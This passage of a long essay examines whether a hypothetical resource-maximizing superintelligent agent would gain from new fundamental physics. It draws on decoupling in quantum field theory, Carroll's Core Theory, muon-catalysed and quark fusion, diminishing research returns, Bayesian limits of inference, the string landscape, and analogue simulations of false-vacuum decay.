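where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy at which the new physics begins. Suppose Λ is 10¹³ eV, close to the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider. For a nuclear process at 1 MeV (a million electronvolts), the factor is (10⁶ / 10¹³)² = 10⁻¹⁴. For chemistry at 1 eV, it is 10⁻²⁶.

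The fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, so a correction of one part in 10¹⁴ is less than a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple onto a table. For a kilogram of petrol, the same correction is about half a microjoule.

These figures make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. An electron confined to an atom has a momentum corresponding to several thousand eV, and a proton in a nucleus has one corresponding to about 10⁸ eV. If those are the right energies to use in the formula, the factors are closer to 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, which an engineer could still ignore.

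Every tenfold increase in Λ makes the effect a hundred times smaller. An agent that kept searching at higher energies would therefore be looking for physics with less and less effect on ordinary matter.

### Where the suppression fails

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) lists three conditions for the theorem: the masses must be well separated, the energy must be far below the heavy masses, and the full theory must be renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measured constants is enough to remove the infinities from its calculations. General relativity fails the last condition, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover quantum gravity, although physicists who treat gravity as an effective theory find the same kind of suppression.

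*TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) describes another exception, for particles that get their mass solely from a field that light particles also depend on. One example is the top quark, which gets its mass from the Higgs field. A heavier top quark would interact with the field more strongly, so its influence on lighter particles wouldn't fade. Physicists used that influence to estimate the top quark's mass before they found it. This exception can't apply far beyond present energies, because a particle much heavier than about 10¹² eV would need an interaction too strong for the theory to make sense.

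Nobody knows why the mass of the Higgs boson is so small, since quantum corrections should raise it towards the heaviest masses in the theory. *Renormalization, Decoupling and the Hierarchy Problem* (2024) notes that the original theorem sets masses of this kind aside. The puzzle matters to theorists, but an engineer can again use the measured value.

An agent might want to change such constants instead of measuring them. The masses of electrons and quarks depend on the strength of the Higgs field, so altering the field would alter matter. In the Standard Model, switching the field off in one cubic millimetre would take about 2.5 × 10³⁶ joules, as much as the Sun gives off in two hundred years. That rules out changing constants as a manufacturing process, unless some undiscovered field sets other constants and is much easier to change.

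A more serious objection is that suppression only makes a process rare, and a rare process can matter a great deal if nothing else has the same effect. The weak force is the standard example. The W boson that carries it has a mass-energy of 8 × 10¹⁰ eV, so the formula gives a suppression factor of about 10⁻¹⁰ at 1 MeV. Yet the Sun could not start fusing hydrogen without the weak force, because only the weak force turns protons into neutrons. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* calls the weak interaction a prominent case of non-decoupling.

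The agent might hope for another force like this. If one existed with the strength of the weak force and a carrier at 10¹³ eV, processes that depended on it alone would run about 240 million times more slowly than comparable weak ones. A decay that takes a free neutron 15 minutes would take nearly 7,000 years. Decays that slow are still detectable. Marie and Pierre Curie noticed the radiation from radium, which has a half-life of 1,600 years, with simple equipment in 1898. If common nuclei could release energy through the new force, they would be radioactive, and somebody would have detected their radiation.

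Physicists look for much rarer processes by watching more matter. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors water that contains about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If the average proton lived for 10³⁴ years, one of them should decay every year or two. The detector has not confirmed any decays. Many grand unified theories predict that protons do decay, through physics at around 10²⁵ eV. Monitoring enough protons for long enough can therefore reveal effects of physics at energies that no collider approaches, even though those effects are heavily suppressed.

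Detecting a process is much easier than generating useful power from it. If protons and neutrons have an average lifetime of 10³⁵ years, those in the Sun would together release about 60 kilowatts by decaying, enough to run about twenty electric kettles.

Decoupling describes processes that lack the energy to make a heavy particle, so it also has little bearing on heavy particles that already exist, such as stable relics of the early universe. A magnetic monopole would bring its high-energy core into contact with ordinary matter at room temperature, and dark matter may also consist of heavy particles. The suppression formula is not a reason to dismiss either possibility.

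### Carroll's argument about everyday matter

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll goes further and argues that known physics already contains all the fundamental laws at work in everyday life, including biology, chemistry and present technology. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity in weak gravity. He conservatively estimates that experiments have tested it up to energies of 10¹¹ eV, allowing for the way a proton's constituents share its energy. This is a hundred thousand times the energy of a typical nuclear reaction.

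Carroll argues that any undiscovered particle that affected electrons or quarks enough to matter in daily life would already have turned up in colliders, provided they had enough energy to make it. His argument relies on crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that links different processes involving the same particles. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce the unknown particle together with its own antiparticle. The same calculation covers both events, so the strength of the first determines the strength of the second.

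This argument does not rule out particles that are too heavy to make or that interact very feebly. But decoupling applies to the heavy ones, and the feebly interacting ones pass through matter with almost no effect. Separate experiments test for new long-range forces. Physicists have measured the pull between small metal objects at distances down to about a twentieth of a millimetre, and any unknown force between them must be weaker than gravity.

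The argument depends on quantum field theory being the right framework in everyday conditions, and it is strongest for single particles. Collisions would hardly ever make a monopole or a Q-ball, so failure to find one in a collider is weak evidence about how it would affect matter that touched it.

*How many new particles do we need after the Higgs boson?* (2014) requires a complete theory only to describe every phenomenon anyone has observed. The Standard Model and general relativity come very close to meeting this standard. But nobody can ever be sure that every phenomenon has been observed, because some might be too distant, too brief or too weak for instruments to detect.

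### Earlier claims that physics was complete

People have said before that physics was nearly finished. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who had measured the speed of light more precisely than anyone else, said that the most important fundamental laws and facts were firmly established. He expected future discoveries to come from measurements in the sixth decimal place. Within eleven years physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck and Albert Einstein had begun quantum theory and relativity. Radioactivity is an especially strong reason to doubt that known physics is enough for engineering, because it revealed a vast store of energy in a mineral that people had handled for centuries.

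Carroll's claim is narrower than Michelson's. It concerns only the laws that govern ordinary matter in ordinary conditions, and leaves room for discoveries about dark matter, the early universe or the inside of black holes.

In a blog post, *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, Carroll says that a successful quantum field theory comes with a specific account of where it should be accurate. Newton's mechanics had no such account, so no one could have worked out from his equations that they would fail near the speed of light.

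Perhaps the most telling difference between 1894 and today is in what physicists couldn't explain. In 1894 they couldn't explain everyday phenomena, such as why hot iron glows red before it glows white, why each chemical element gives off its own set of colours, or what had kept the Sun burning for as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. Today's main gaps concern galaxies, the first moments of the universe and the nature of gravity. The gap closest to everyday experience is that the Standard Model doesn't explain why neutrinos have mass, but neutrinos pass through the Earth almost never interacting with it.

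I think this makes Carroll's claim much more secure than Michelson's.

It doesn't settle whether known physics is enough for the agent's engineering, because the agent isn't confined to everyday conditions. A machine built around a black hole would operate partly under conditions in which no one has tested the Core Theory.

### Why the laws are not enough

Knowing the basic laws is also far from knowing what they allow. The classic argument for this is the physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but rejects the idea that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Anderson wrote that "Psychology is not applied biology", because each level of complexity has properties that require new concepts.

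His examples are three molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen tunnels through the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, inverting the pyramid each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts a tenth as often. A sugar molecule made by a living thing has about 40 atoms and a definite handedness, and it never inverts. The same laws govern all three, but the idea of inversion, which is essential for understanding ammonia, is useless for the sugar.

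Superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry electric current without resistance, took even longer to understand. Anderson noted that physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before they explained it. The explanation led Brian Josephson to predict a new effect in superconductors. Anderson expected that effect to play a large part in future computers, and many of today's quantum processors use it.

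Anderson thought that the more particle physicists learned about fundamental laws, the less relevant those laws seemed to the rest of science. *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers* similarly says that physicists have a remarkably complete description of the basic interactions of ordinary matter but will never derive the mechanism of the cell cycle from it.

This suggests that the next superconductor is more likely to come from studying materials than from colliding protons. It also means that even if known physics suffices, much difficult engineering remains. A superintelligence might be much better than people at working out the consequences of known laws, and so get more use out of them.

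### What past discoveries were good for

The history of particle physics roughly fits this picture. The table lists only direct uses of the particles, not uses of accelerators and detectors.

| Particle | Discovered | Average lifetime | Direct uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | 1897 | No decay ever seen | Electronics |
| Neutron | 1932 | 15 minutes alone; no limit in stable nuclei | Nuclear power, weapons, medical isotopes |
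| Positron | 1932 | No limit until it meets an electron | Medical scans |
| Muon | 1936 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ seconds | Imaging the inside of volcanoes and pyramids |
| Charged pion | 1947 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ seconds | Trials of cancer treatment |
| W and Z bosons | 1983 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds | None |
| Top quark | 1995 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds | None |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | About 10⁻²² seconds | None |

Carroll suggests that the pion was arguably the last particle discovered that has been used in technology. The first working reactor came ten years after the discovery of the neutron, but the W and Z bosons still have no technological use more than forty years after their discovery.

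Ordinary matter is full of neutrons and electrons, but a Higgs boson or a top quark has to be made. This difference limits what an optimist could draw from past failures to foresee uses. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first reactor ran. But neutrons make up about half the weight of most ordinary matter, so physicists who studied them were studying something people already had by the tonne. A top quark would decay before crossing a proton, even at nearly the speed of light.

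Heavier particles should generally be short-lived, since they usually have more lighter particles to decay into. A conserved property can prevent decay, as electric charge does for the electron, so an undiscovered heavy particle could still be stable. The table has only a handful of entries and can't rule that out.

Particle physics has had many indirect uses. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information. Demand for superconducting magnets in accelerators helped create the industry that supplies hospital scanners, and hospitals treat tumours with small accelerators. None of these uses depended on what the experiments found. People may need a large scientific project to produce such inventions, but an agent that wanted better magnets could work on magnets directly.

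### Muon-catalysed fusion

The muon came close to having a much larger use. In 1947 Charles Frank pointed out that a negative muon could make nuclei fuse without great heat. The best fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. A muon is 207 times as heavy as an electron, so in an electron's place it orbits about 207 times closer to the nucleus. It can then hold a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus about 280 femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), compared with about 74,000 femtometres between the nuclei in an ordinary hydrogen molecule. At that distance the nuclei fuse within about a trillionth of a second, which releases 17.6 MeV and usually frees the muon to cause another fusion.

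The muon can't do this for ever. It decays after 2.2 microseconds on average, and sometimes it sticks to the helium nucleus that the fusion produces. Yin, Kou and Chen (2026), in *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion*, calculate the average number of fusions per muon as

X = 1 / (λ_μ/λ_c + ω)

where λ_μ is the rate at which muons decay, λ_c is the rate at which a muon goes through the cycle, and ω is the chance of sticking each time. With 4.55 × 10⁵ decays and 2 × 10⁸ cycles per second, and a sticking chance of 0.45%, X comes to 148. The highest number anyone has observed, according to Kalow, Hinchen and colleagues (2026), in *The MuFusE Large-Volume Diamond Anvil Cell for Exploring Muon-Catalyzed Fusion*, is 150, give or take 20.

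A muon that causes 150 fusions releases about 2,600 MeV. Making and delivering it takes about 5,000 MeV at present facilities, so the process returns roughly half the energy put in. It would break even at 284 fusions per muon. A power station would need many more because turning heat into electricity loses energy, and *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 would give a comfortable margin.

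The formula also shows that even with an infinitely fast cycle, sticking would limit each muon to 222 fusions, too few to break even. *A Lawson-inspired Cycle-Closure Criterion for Deuterium--Tritium Muon-Catalyzed Fusion* (2026) makes the more general point that faster cycles, less sticking and muons that take less energy to make are not interchangeable. More muons don't help either. *The muon collider* (2026) describes a design that would inject about 9 × 10¹⁹ negative muons a year. If each one caused 150 fusions, a year's supply would release less energy than burning a tonne of petrol.

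Yin and colleagues hope to reduce sticking by aligning the spins of the muons and the fuel nuclei. They list 292 fusions per muon for an optimistic version, just above break-even, but their formula gives only 214 with the values they list. They get above 500 by adding several more techniques, and describe such figures as projections that nobody has demonstrated.

Experimental results are slightly more encouraging. Kalow and colleagues, several of whom work for Acceleron Fusion, report that measured sticking in dense fuel is typically 10 to 50% lower than standard theory predicts. They have built a diamond anvil cell that squeezes the fuel to about 9,000 times atmospheric pressure in a muon beam, to measure sticking in conditions no one has tried.

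The agent could look for ways to reduce the 5,000 MeV needed to make each muon. A muon's mass-energy is only 106 MeV, so nearly all of that energy is wasted, and a much more efficient muon source might let the process produce more energy than it uses. Building one would be a major engineering achievement, but it would use a particle physicists have known about since 1936. The agent would gain only a more convenient way to fuse hydrogen.

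### Quark fusion

Quarks can release energy when they rearrange, much as nuclei do. Karliner and Rosner (2017), in *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, considered the Λ_b, a relative of the neutron that contains one heavy bottom quark. When two of them meet, the bottom quarks can end up together in one particle, leaving an ordinary proton or neutron behind. Two bottom quarks bind with an energy of about 280 MeV, and the reaction should release about 138 MeV, nearly eight times as much as the fusion of deuterium and tritium. The 138 MeV figure relies on a predicted mass for the particle with two bottom quarks. For the lighter charm quark, experimenters have measured all the masses, and the equivalent reaction releases 12 MeV.

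The reaction releases little more than 1% of the energy needed to make the two Λ_b particles it uses. Each contains a bottom quark and has a mass-energy of about 5,620 MeV, so making a pair takes at least 11,240 MeV. The agent also can't stockpile them, because particles with a bottom quark last only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² seconds. Karliner and Rosner calculate that even a fast one, with 10,000 MeV of energy, would travel only about a millimetre. The reaction takes around 10⁻²³ seconds, so two that happened to touch would have ample time to react, but they decay too quickly for anyone to gather enough for a chain reaction.

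A stable, heavy particle with the muon's charge would change both calculations. The agent could knock it loose from the helium nuclei it stuck to and keep reusing it, so the energy spent making it would hardly matter. Searches have found no such particle. Here, at least, the case for diminishing returns assumes that none exists, which further experiments could disprove.

### The rising cost of discovery

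Discoveries in particle physics have become much harder to make. James Chadwick found the neutron with apparatus that fitted on a bench. Finding the Higgs boson required the Large Hadron Collider and two teams of about 3,000 scientists each.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science generally progresses this way. Researchers explore what their instruments can reach, and then need more powerful ones to find anything new. He proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of total effort. Suppose, for illustration, that each discovery takes twice the resources of the one before. An agent with 10³⁰ times humanity's resources could then make only about a hundred more discoveries than people could.

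Economists have also found that research productivity is falling in industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers with the progress they made. Chip makers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density as they did in the early 1970s. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

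This evidence against colliders is weaker than it looks. Bloom and colleagues studied chips, crops and medicines, where nearly all the progress came from applying known laws. If anything, their results show that engineering with known physics has diminishing returns too. They also counted human researchers, who are slow to train and can't be copied. A discovery that takes twice the resources may still be worth making if it is more than twice as valuable.

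### Technological maturity

The agent might eventually run out of engineering to do by reaching technological maturity, the state in which an agent has developed nearly every worthwhile capability that physical law allows. Bostrom (2009) gave a reason to expect something like it in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He thought the order of research would affect when a capability arrived, but not whether it did.

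He also described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so. A collider near the Planck energy could be an example of either.

The engineer Eric Drexler estimates what a mature technology could do by using established physical laws, derivation and simulation to study machines that nobody can build yet. He has called this method exploratory engineering and also "theoretical applied science", the name Bostrom uses. Drexler applied it to machines with parts made of single molecules. If such a design works on paper with generous safety margins, then technology can achieve at least that much, and possibly more.

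That minimum matters because, as the two power-plant designs illustrated, the agent should spend fewer resources testing a new theory when its known options are better. Using Drexler's method, the agent could learn before building anything that known physics still allows large improvements in technology. Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, so an AI would almost certainly gain more at first from better chips than from a better collider.

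Fundamental physics becomes more valuable relative to engineering as the agent approaches technological maturity. Once it has done everything the known laws allow, only new physics can help it get more from each kilogram. It also can't be sure it has reached maturity, because maturity depends on what physical law actually allows, and the agent knows only the laws it has discovered. An agent with billions of years ahead of it could therefore neglect fundamental physics for a very long time, then turn to it because everything else was done.

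## Whether theory, simulation and observation could replace the experiments

An agent that has exhausted the uses of known physics will have very powerful computers and all the data anyone has ever recorded. Premise 3 is that it still can't learn what it wants to know without new experiments, and premise 4 is that those experiments require ever higher energies. Both could be false, because the agent might need only more theoretical work and simulation, or a better telescope.

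### What computation can and cannot settle

Physicists have had the equations for quarks and gluons since 1973, but it took them until 2008 to calculate the proton's mass from those equations to within a few per cent. They lacked computing power, which new experiments could not have provided. Dark matter is a different problem because nobody knows which equations describe it. A faster computer can work out what a theory implies, but the agent would still need data to learn which theory is true.

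Suppose it has to choose between theories A and B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The last fraction compares the probabilities that the two theories gave to what happened. Suppose the agent starts 80% confident in A and 20% confident in B, which is odds of 4 to 1. If both theories give every existing observation the same probability, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however long the agent thinks. A single new measurement can change them. If B gives some result a 90% chance and A gives it 10%, seeing that result makes the odds 4 to 9 and raises the probability of B from 20% to 69%.

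Thinking could still help if the agent had been wrong about what A implied. The agent might discover that A contradicts itself, or that old data rule out a prediction of A's that it had overlooked. In either case, the two theories were never tied.

Two real theories seldom make exactly the same predictions. Compare the Standard Model with a version that has one extra particle at 10¹⁵ eV. Because of decoupling, their predictions for collisions at 10¹² eV would typically differ by about one part in a million. A count of N random events varies by about √N, so the agent would need at least 10¹² events of the right kind to notice the difference. The Large Hadron Collider has produced only tens of millions of Higgs bosons. With so few events, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule stays very close to 1, and the odds between the two theories barely change. An agent that could collect enough events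 and measure them accurately enough could detect the particle without reaching 10¹⁵ eV.

### How much more a better reasoner could learn

People may be nowhere near the limit of what existing data can teach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, people are much cleverer than we are, and Einsteins are a thousand times as common. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about six weeks they produce a pattern of some four million bits. After years of work, researchers conclude that it is probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' models predict the other 224. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and it fits the five-dimensional model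 and rules out the main rival.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He also wrote that this kind of inference is limited, because one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it.

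His earlier essay *Einstein's Arrogance* calculates that picking out one theory from 100 million equally likely ones takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse measurements of 1919 went against general relativity, he replied that the theory was correct anyway. Yudkowsky thinks this was reasonable, because Einstein could hardly have found the right equations without enough evidence to single them out, and he probably had more than the minimum.

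A reader commenting on *Einstein's Arrogance* objected that most theorists who feel sure of their theories are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Einstein's own history supports the objection. In 1913 he published an earlier set of equations for gravity and defended them for two years before giving them up.

A computational physicist has also replied to the claim about the apple, calling it wrong or at least misleading in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* By a rough calculation, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first and third frames of ordinary video. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by less than one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is about a tenth of the width of an atom. No webcam could detect that. The superintelligence could invent both theories,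 but the video would give it no evidence for favouring one over the other.

Mercury's orbit is better evidence for Yudkowsky's general point. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century, went unexplained for 56 years until general relativity accounted for it. A cleverer physicist might have explained it decades earlier with no new observations. But Le Verrier thought an unseen planet was responsible, and he had good reason to, since he had predicted Neptune from a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers had to look for the planet to rule it out.

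A superintelligence might find other clues of this kind in data that people already have. Machine learning has already made modest improvements to how physicists analyze data. *AI's black box problem*, a 2026 Physics World feature by Malone, cites a review which found that the search for the Higgs boson at CERN would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity without machine learning. More recently, physicists have trained programs on ordinary collisions to flag unusual ones, so they don't have to specify in advance what a new particle would look like. In 2024 the team that runs ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors at CERN's collider, reported such a search and found no significant departure from the Standard Model.

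The agent also can't reanalyse data that wasn't saved. Bunches of protons cross inside each of the large detectors about 40 million times a second, and the detectors save complete records of only a few thousand of those crossings each second. If the fast selection system discarded the interesting ones, the agent can't recover them, however intelligent it is.

### Too many theories

The agent might not be able to reach the final theory by mathematics alone, although theorists have sometimes made discoveries this way. In 1928 Paul Dirac combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, and his equation turned out to require a positively charged partner of the electron, which Carl Anderson found in cosmic rays four years later. But many theorists also thought there were good mathematical reasons to expect supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. They hoped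 the Large Hadron Collider would find some of these partners, and it has found none.

String theory shows how far the data might fall short. It has very few adjustable constants, but its equations require extra dimensions of space, which must be curled up too small to see. Each way of curling them up gives a world with different particles and forces. A common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, but in 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang found a single shape for the extra dimensions that might allow 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰.

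Yudkowsky's method of counting bits applies here too. If 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions were equally likely, the agent would need about 1,660 bits to single one out. By a rough count, the measured constants of particle physics supply about 300 bits, and the extreme smallness of dark energy might supply another 400. About 10²⁹⁰ solutions would still fit. If the larger estimate of the number of solutions is right, the agent would need about 900,000 bits.

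A bigger collider would hardly help. Discovering a particle and measuring its mass to within 1% would provide about 7 bits of information. Reaching a unique answer would take hundreds of such measurements, and there may not be hundreds of particles to find.

The agent might also lack enough computing power. In 2006 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that, in simplified models of string theory, finding a solution with as little dark energy as our universe has is in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. So the agent could be unable to work out what its own theory implies, even with all the data it wanted.

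A resource-maximizing AI doesn't need a unique answer, though, because it can ignore differences between solutions that allow the same power plants and computers. If every solution that fits the data rules out an efficient way to make protons decay, the AI has learned what it needs. If some do and others don't, it should look for a measurement that would distinguish between the solutions, and only some of those measurements would require a collider.

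### What a simulation can answer

Particle physicists usually calculate the results of a collision by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for one way the particles could interact. The number of diagrams grows extremely fast as physicists try to make the calculation more precise, and after a certain point, adding more makes the answer worse. The method fails altogether for quarks inside a proton, because the strong force between them is too powerful.

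*Quantum Computation of Scattering in Scalar Quantum Field Theories* (2011) identifies lattice field theory as the main alternative. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and use a supercomputer to average over a large sample of the ways the fields could be arranged on it. The finer the grid, the closer the result is to that of the continuous theory. They must supply the masses of the quarks and the strength of the force between them, and the calculation gives the properties of whatever the quarks form.

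The muon's magnetism shows the value of these calculations. In 2021, experimenters at Fermilab measured it and found a clear mismatch with the accepted prediction. Many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible. But new lattice calculations showed that physicists had been wrong about what the Standard Model implied, and by 2025 the revised prediction agreed with the final measurement. The prediction is still about four times less certain than the measurement, so a better computer might reveal a real mismatch in existing data.

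Lattice methods work well for static quantities such as ratios of masses, but are poor at following a collision from start to finish. Jordan, Lee and Preskill (2011), in *Quantum Algorithms for Quantum Field Theories*, showed how a quantum computer could do this for one of the simplest theories of interacting particles. The computer

1. stores the strength of the field at each point of a grid in a handful of qubits, the quantum version of bits;
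2. sets up empty space in a version of the theory where particles don't affect one another;
3. adds the incoming particles, well apart;
4. slowly turns on the interaction and lets the particles meet;
5. turns the interaction off again and measures what comes out.

Quantum theory predicts only probabilities, so each run of the simulation gives one possible outcome, as each collision in an accelerator does. The number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the energy, the number of particles and the accuracy. For weak interactions in three dimensions of space, results ten times as accurate take nearly 4,000 times as many steps. That is still far fewer than any known method for ordinary computers would take in the hardest cases.

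With a version of this algorithm for the whole Standard Model, the agent could replace some experiments, such as those on sphaleron processes, in which a high-energy collision would turn quarks into antileptons. The Standard Model already determines how often this would happen, but theorists have struggled to calculate the rate. A large enough quantum computer could calculate it at energies that no collider reaches.

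That answer would be right only if the Standard Model still held at those energies. The algorithm of Jordan and colleagues takes a theory as input, including its masses and interaction strengths. The simulated collision follows that theory exactly, so it can never produce a particle that the theory doesn't include.

### Imitating the decay of the vacuum

An experiment on vacuum decay is the one an agent would most like to replace with something safer. Physicists call the lowest-energy state of a field its vacuum. A false vacuum is a state that survives small disturbances although a lower one exists. The theory that Sidney Coleman developed in the 1970s says that a false vacuum decays when a bubble of the lower state, the true vacuum, appears by chance and is large enough to grow. In the simplest case, a bubble of radius R has energy

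E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of the bubble's surface and ε is the energy gained from each unit of its volume. Bubbles with a radius below 2σ/ε shrink, and larger ones keep growing.

Between 2023 and 2026, several groups reproduced this process in systems that pose no danger. *Observation of false vacuum decay via bubble formation in ferromagnetic superfluids* (Zenesini, Berti and colleagues, 2023; published in Nature Physics in January 2024) describes an experiment in Trento, Italy, on a cigar-shaped cloud of very cold sodium atoms. Each atom could be in either of two spin states. The team put the whole cloud in one state, then adjusted the microwaves that linked the two until the other had less energy. A bubble of the lower-energy state then appeared in the middle of the cloud. The typical wait ranged from a few thousandths to a few tenths of a second,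 depending on the adjustment roughly as the theory predicts.

The Trento bubbles formed mostly because of heat. The team estimated an effective temperature of about 250 billionths of a degree above absolute zero in the part of the cloud where the bubbles appeared, and quantum effects should dominate only below about 50 billionths. *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena* (2025) counts the role of heat as a major departure from the original idea, and describes a separate experiment in Cambridge as a qualitative analogy whose numerical accuracy still needs study. Newcastle University (2024), which had physicists on the Trento team, described the ultimate goal as decay at absolute zero, driven by quantum fluctuations alone.

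Vodeb, Desaules and colleagues (2025), in *Stirring the false vacuum via interacting quantized bubbles*, simulated false-vacuum decay on a ring of 5,564 superconducting qubits in a commercial quantum machine in Jülich, Germany. In a ring, a bubble is a row of flipped qubits, and its surface is the row's two ends. Forming the ends takes a fixed amount of energy, while the energy released grows with the length of the row, so bubbles of one particular length form most readily at a given setting. The team saw bubbles of up to 306 qubits. In empty space, a large enough bubble would keep spreading by itself, but a large bubble in the ring could grow only by taking qubits from a neighbouring one.

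The experiment that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Probing false vacuum decay and bubble nucleation in a Rydberg atom array*, Chao, Ge and colleagues (2025) held 16 and later 24 rubidium atoms in a ring and used lasers to excite every second one. Excited atoms repel each other strongly, so both alternating patterns were stable against small changes. The lasers also gave one pattern more energy than the other. The theory predicts that the higher-energy pattern decays exponentially more slowly as this energy difference shrinks.

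When the team started from the plain alternating pattern, the decay did slow, at the same rate in both rings, but it didn't follow the predicted curve. They then prepared an entangled starting state that was closer to a false vacuum, and it decayed more slowly. In simulations of an idealized ring, this state matched the theory over four orders of magnitude. The closest agreement therefore came from the simulations, and the experiment confirmed only part of it. ScienceAlert's *Physicists Simulated a Quantum Process That Could End the Universe* fairly concludes that the experiment supports existing predictions and doesn't directly reveal anything new about vacuum decay.

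Another drawback of a ring is that a bubble's surface stays the same size however long the bubble gets. Pavešić, Moss and Montangero (2026) therefore simulated a flat grid of up to 32 by 32 quantum spins on an ordinary computer in *False vacuum decay in a two-dimensional quantum spin system*. The way the decay rate changed with the energy difference matched the theory's prediction for two dimensions, as did the size at which bubbles started to grow. The bubbles were rounder than expected, given that a square has the shortest boundary on such a grid. Even so, the team wrote that the quantum version of the theory has little experimental or numerical support.

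### Why an imitation cannot reveal the real vacuum

Physicists and philosophers have argued for years about a similar case, the use of flowing fluids to study black holes, which William Unruh suggested in 1981. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, sound can't escape upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. Jeff Steinhauer reported in 2016 that he had detected the equivalent of Hawking radiation in a cloud of very cold atoms. Some philosophers consider such results evidence that real black holes radiate too.

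Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument is circular. The fluid resembles a black hole only if physicists' equations for black holes are right, and those equations depend on the assumption that unknown physics beyond the Planck energy doesn't affect the radiation. An experiment on a fluid can't test that assumption, which is part of what anyone would want to find out.

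Other papers are less strict. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) accepts that analogue experiments can support qualified conclusions about Hawking radiation. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses Bayes' rule to show how they might count as evidence, but finds that their support levels off, so even a very large and varied collection would not be conclusive.

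Even if the optimists are right about vacuum decay, the experiments would not tell the agent how dangerous a collision is. They may show that bubbles form and grow as Coleman's theory says, but the danger depends on whether empty space has a lower-energy state at all, and on the values of σ and ε for empty space. In each experiment the physicists built the lower state themselves and chose how much lower it was. Repeating the experiments could therefore make the agent very sure of the formula, but it would learn nothing about the values of σ and ε for empty space.

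### High energies without a collider

The universe runs its own high-energy experiments. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded a cosmic ray, a particle from space, with about 3 × 10²⁰ eV. It hit a particle in the atmosphere that was practically at rest, which wastes most of the energy, because the debris has to keep moving forward. For a proton of energy E that hits another proton, the collision energy is about

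√(2E × m_p c²)

where m_p c² is the mass-energy of a proton. This comes to 7.5 × 10¹⁴ eV, over fifty times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

Fewer than one such particle with an energy above 10²⁰ eV arrives per square kilometre per century. Even if the agent covered the Earth's entire surface, about 510 million square kilometres, with detectors, it would record at most about five million a year. The Large Hadron Collider produces around a billion collisions a second. The agent would also see only the shower of secondary particles that reached the ground. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has measured more muons in these showers than computer models predict. Most physicists suspect that the models describe the strong force inaccurately, but new physics is hard to rule out.

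Precise measurements on ordinary matter can reach similar energies. If an electron's charge lay slightly off-centre along the axis of its spin, the electron would have an electric dipole moment. The Standard Model predicts a moment far too small for any present instrument to detect, so detecting a larger one would reveal new particles. In 2023 physicists at the JILA institute in Colorado used trapped molecules to find that any such moment is smaller than 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ centimetres times the electron's charge. This rules out many kinds of new particles up to about 10¹³ eV. The effect shrinks with the square of the energy, so an instrument a hundred times as sensitive would reach about 10¹⁴ eV.

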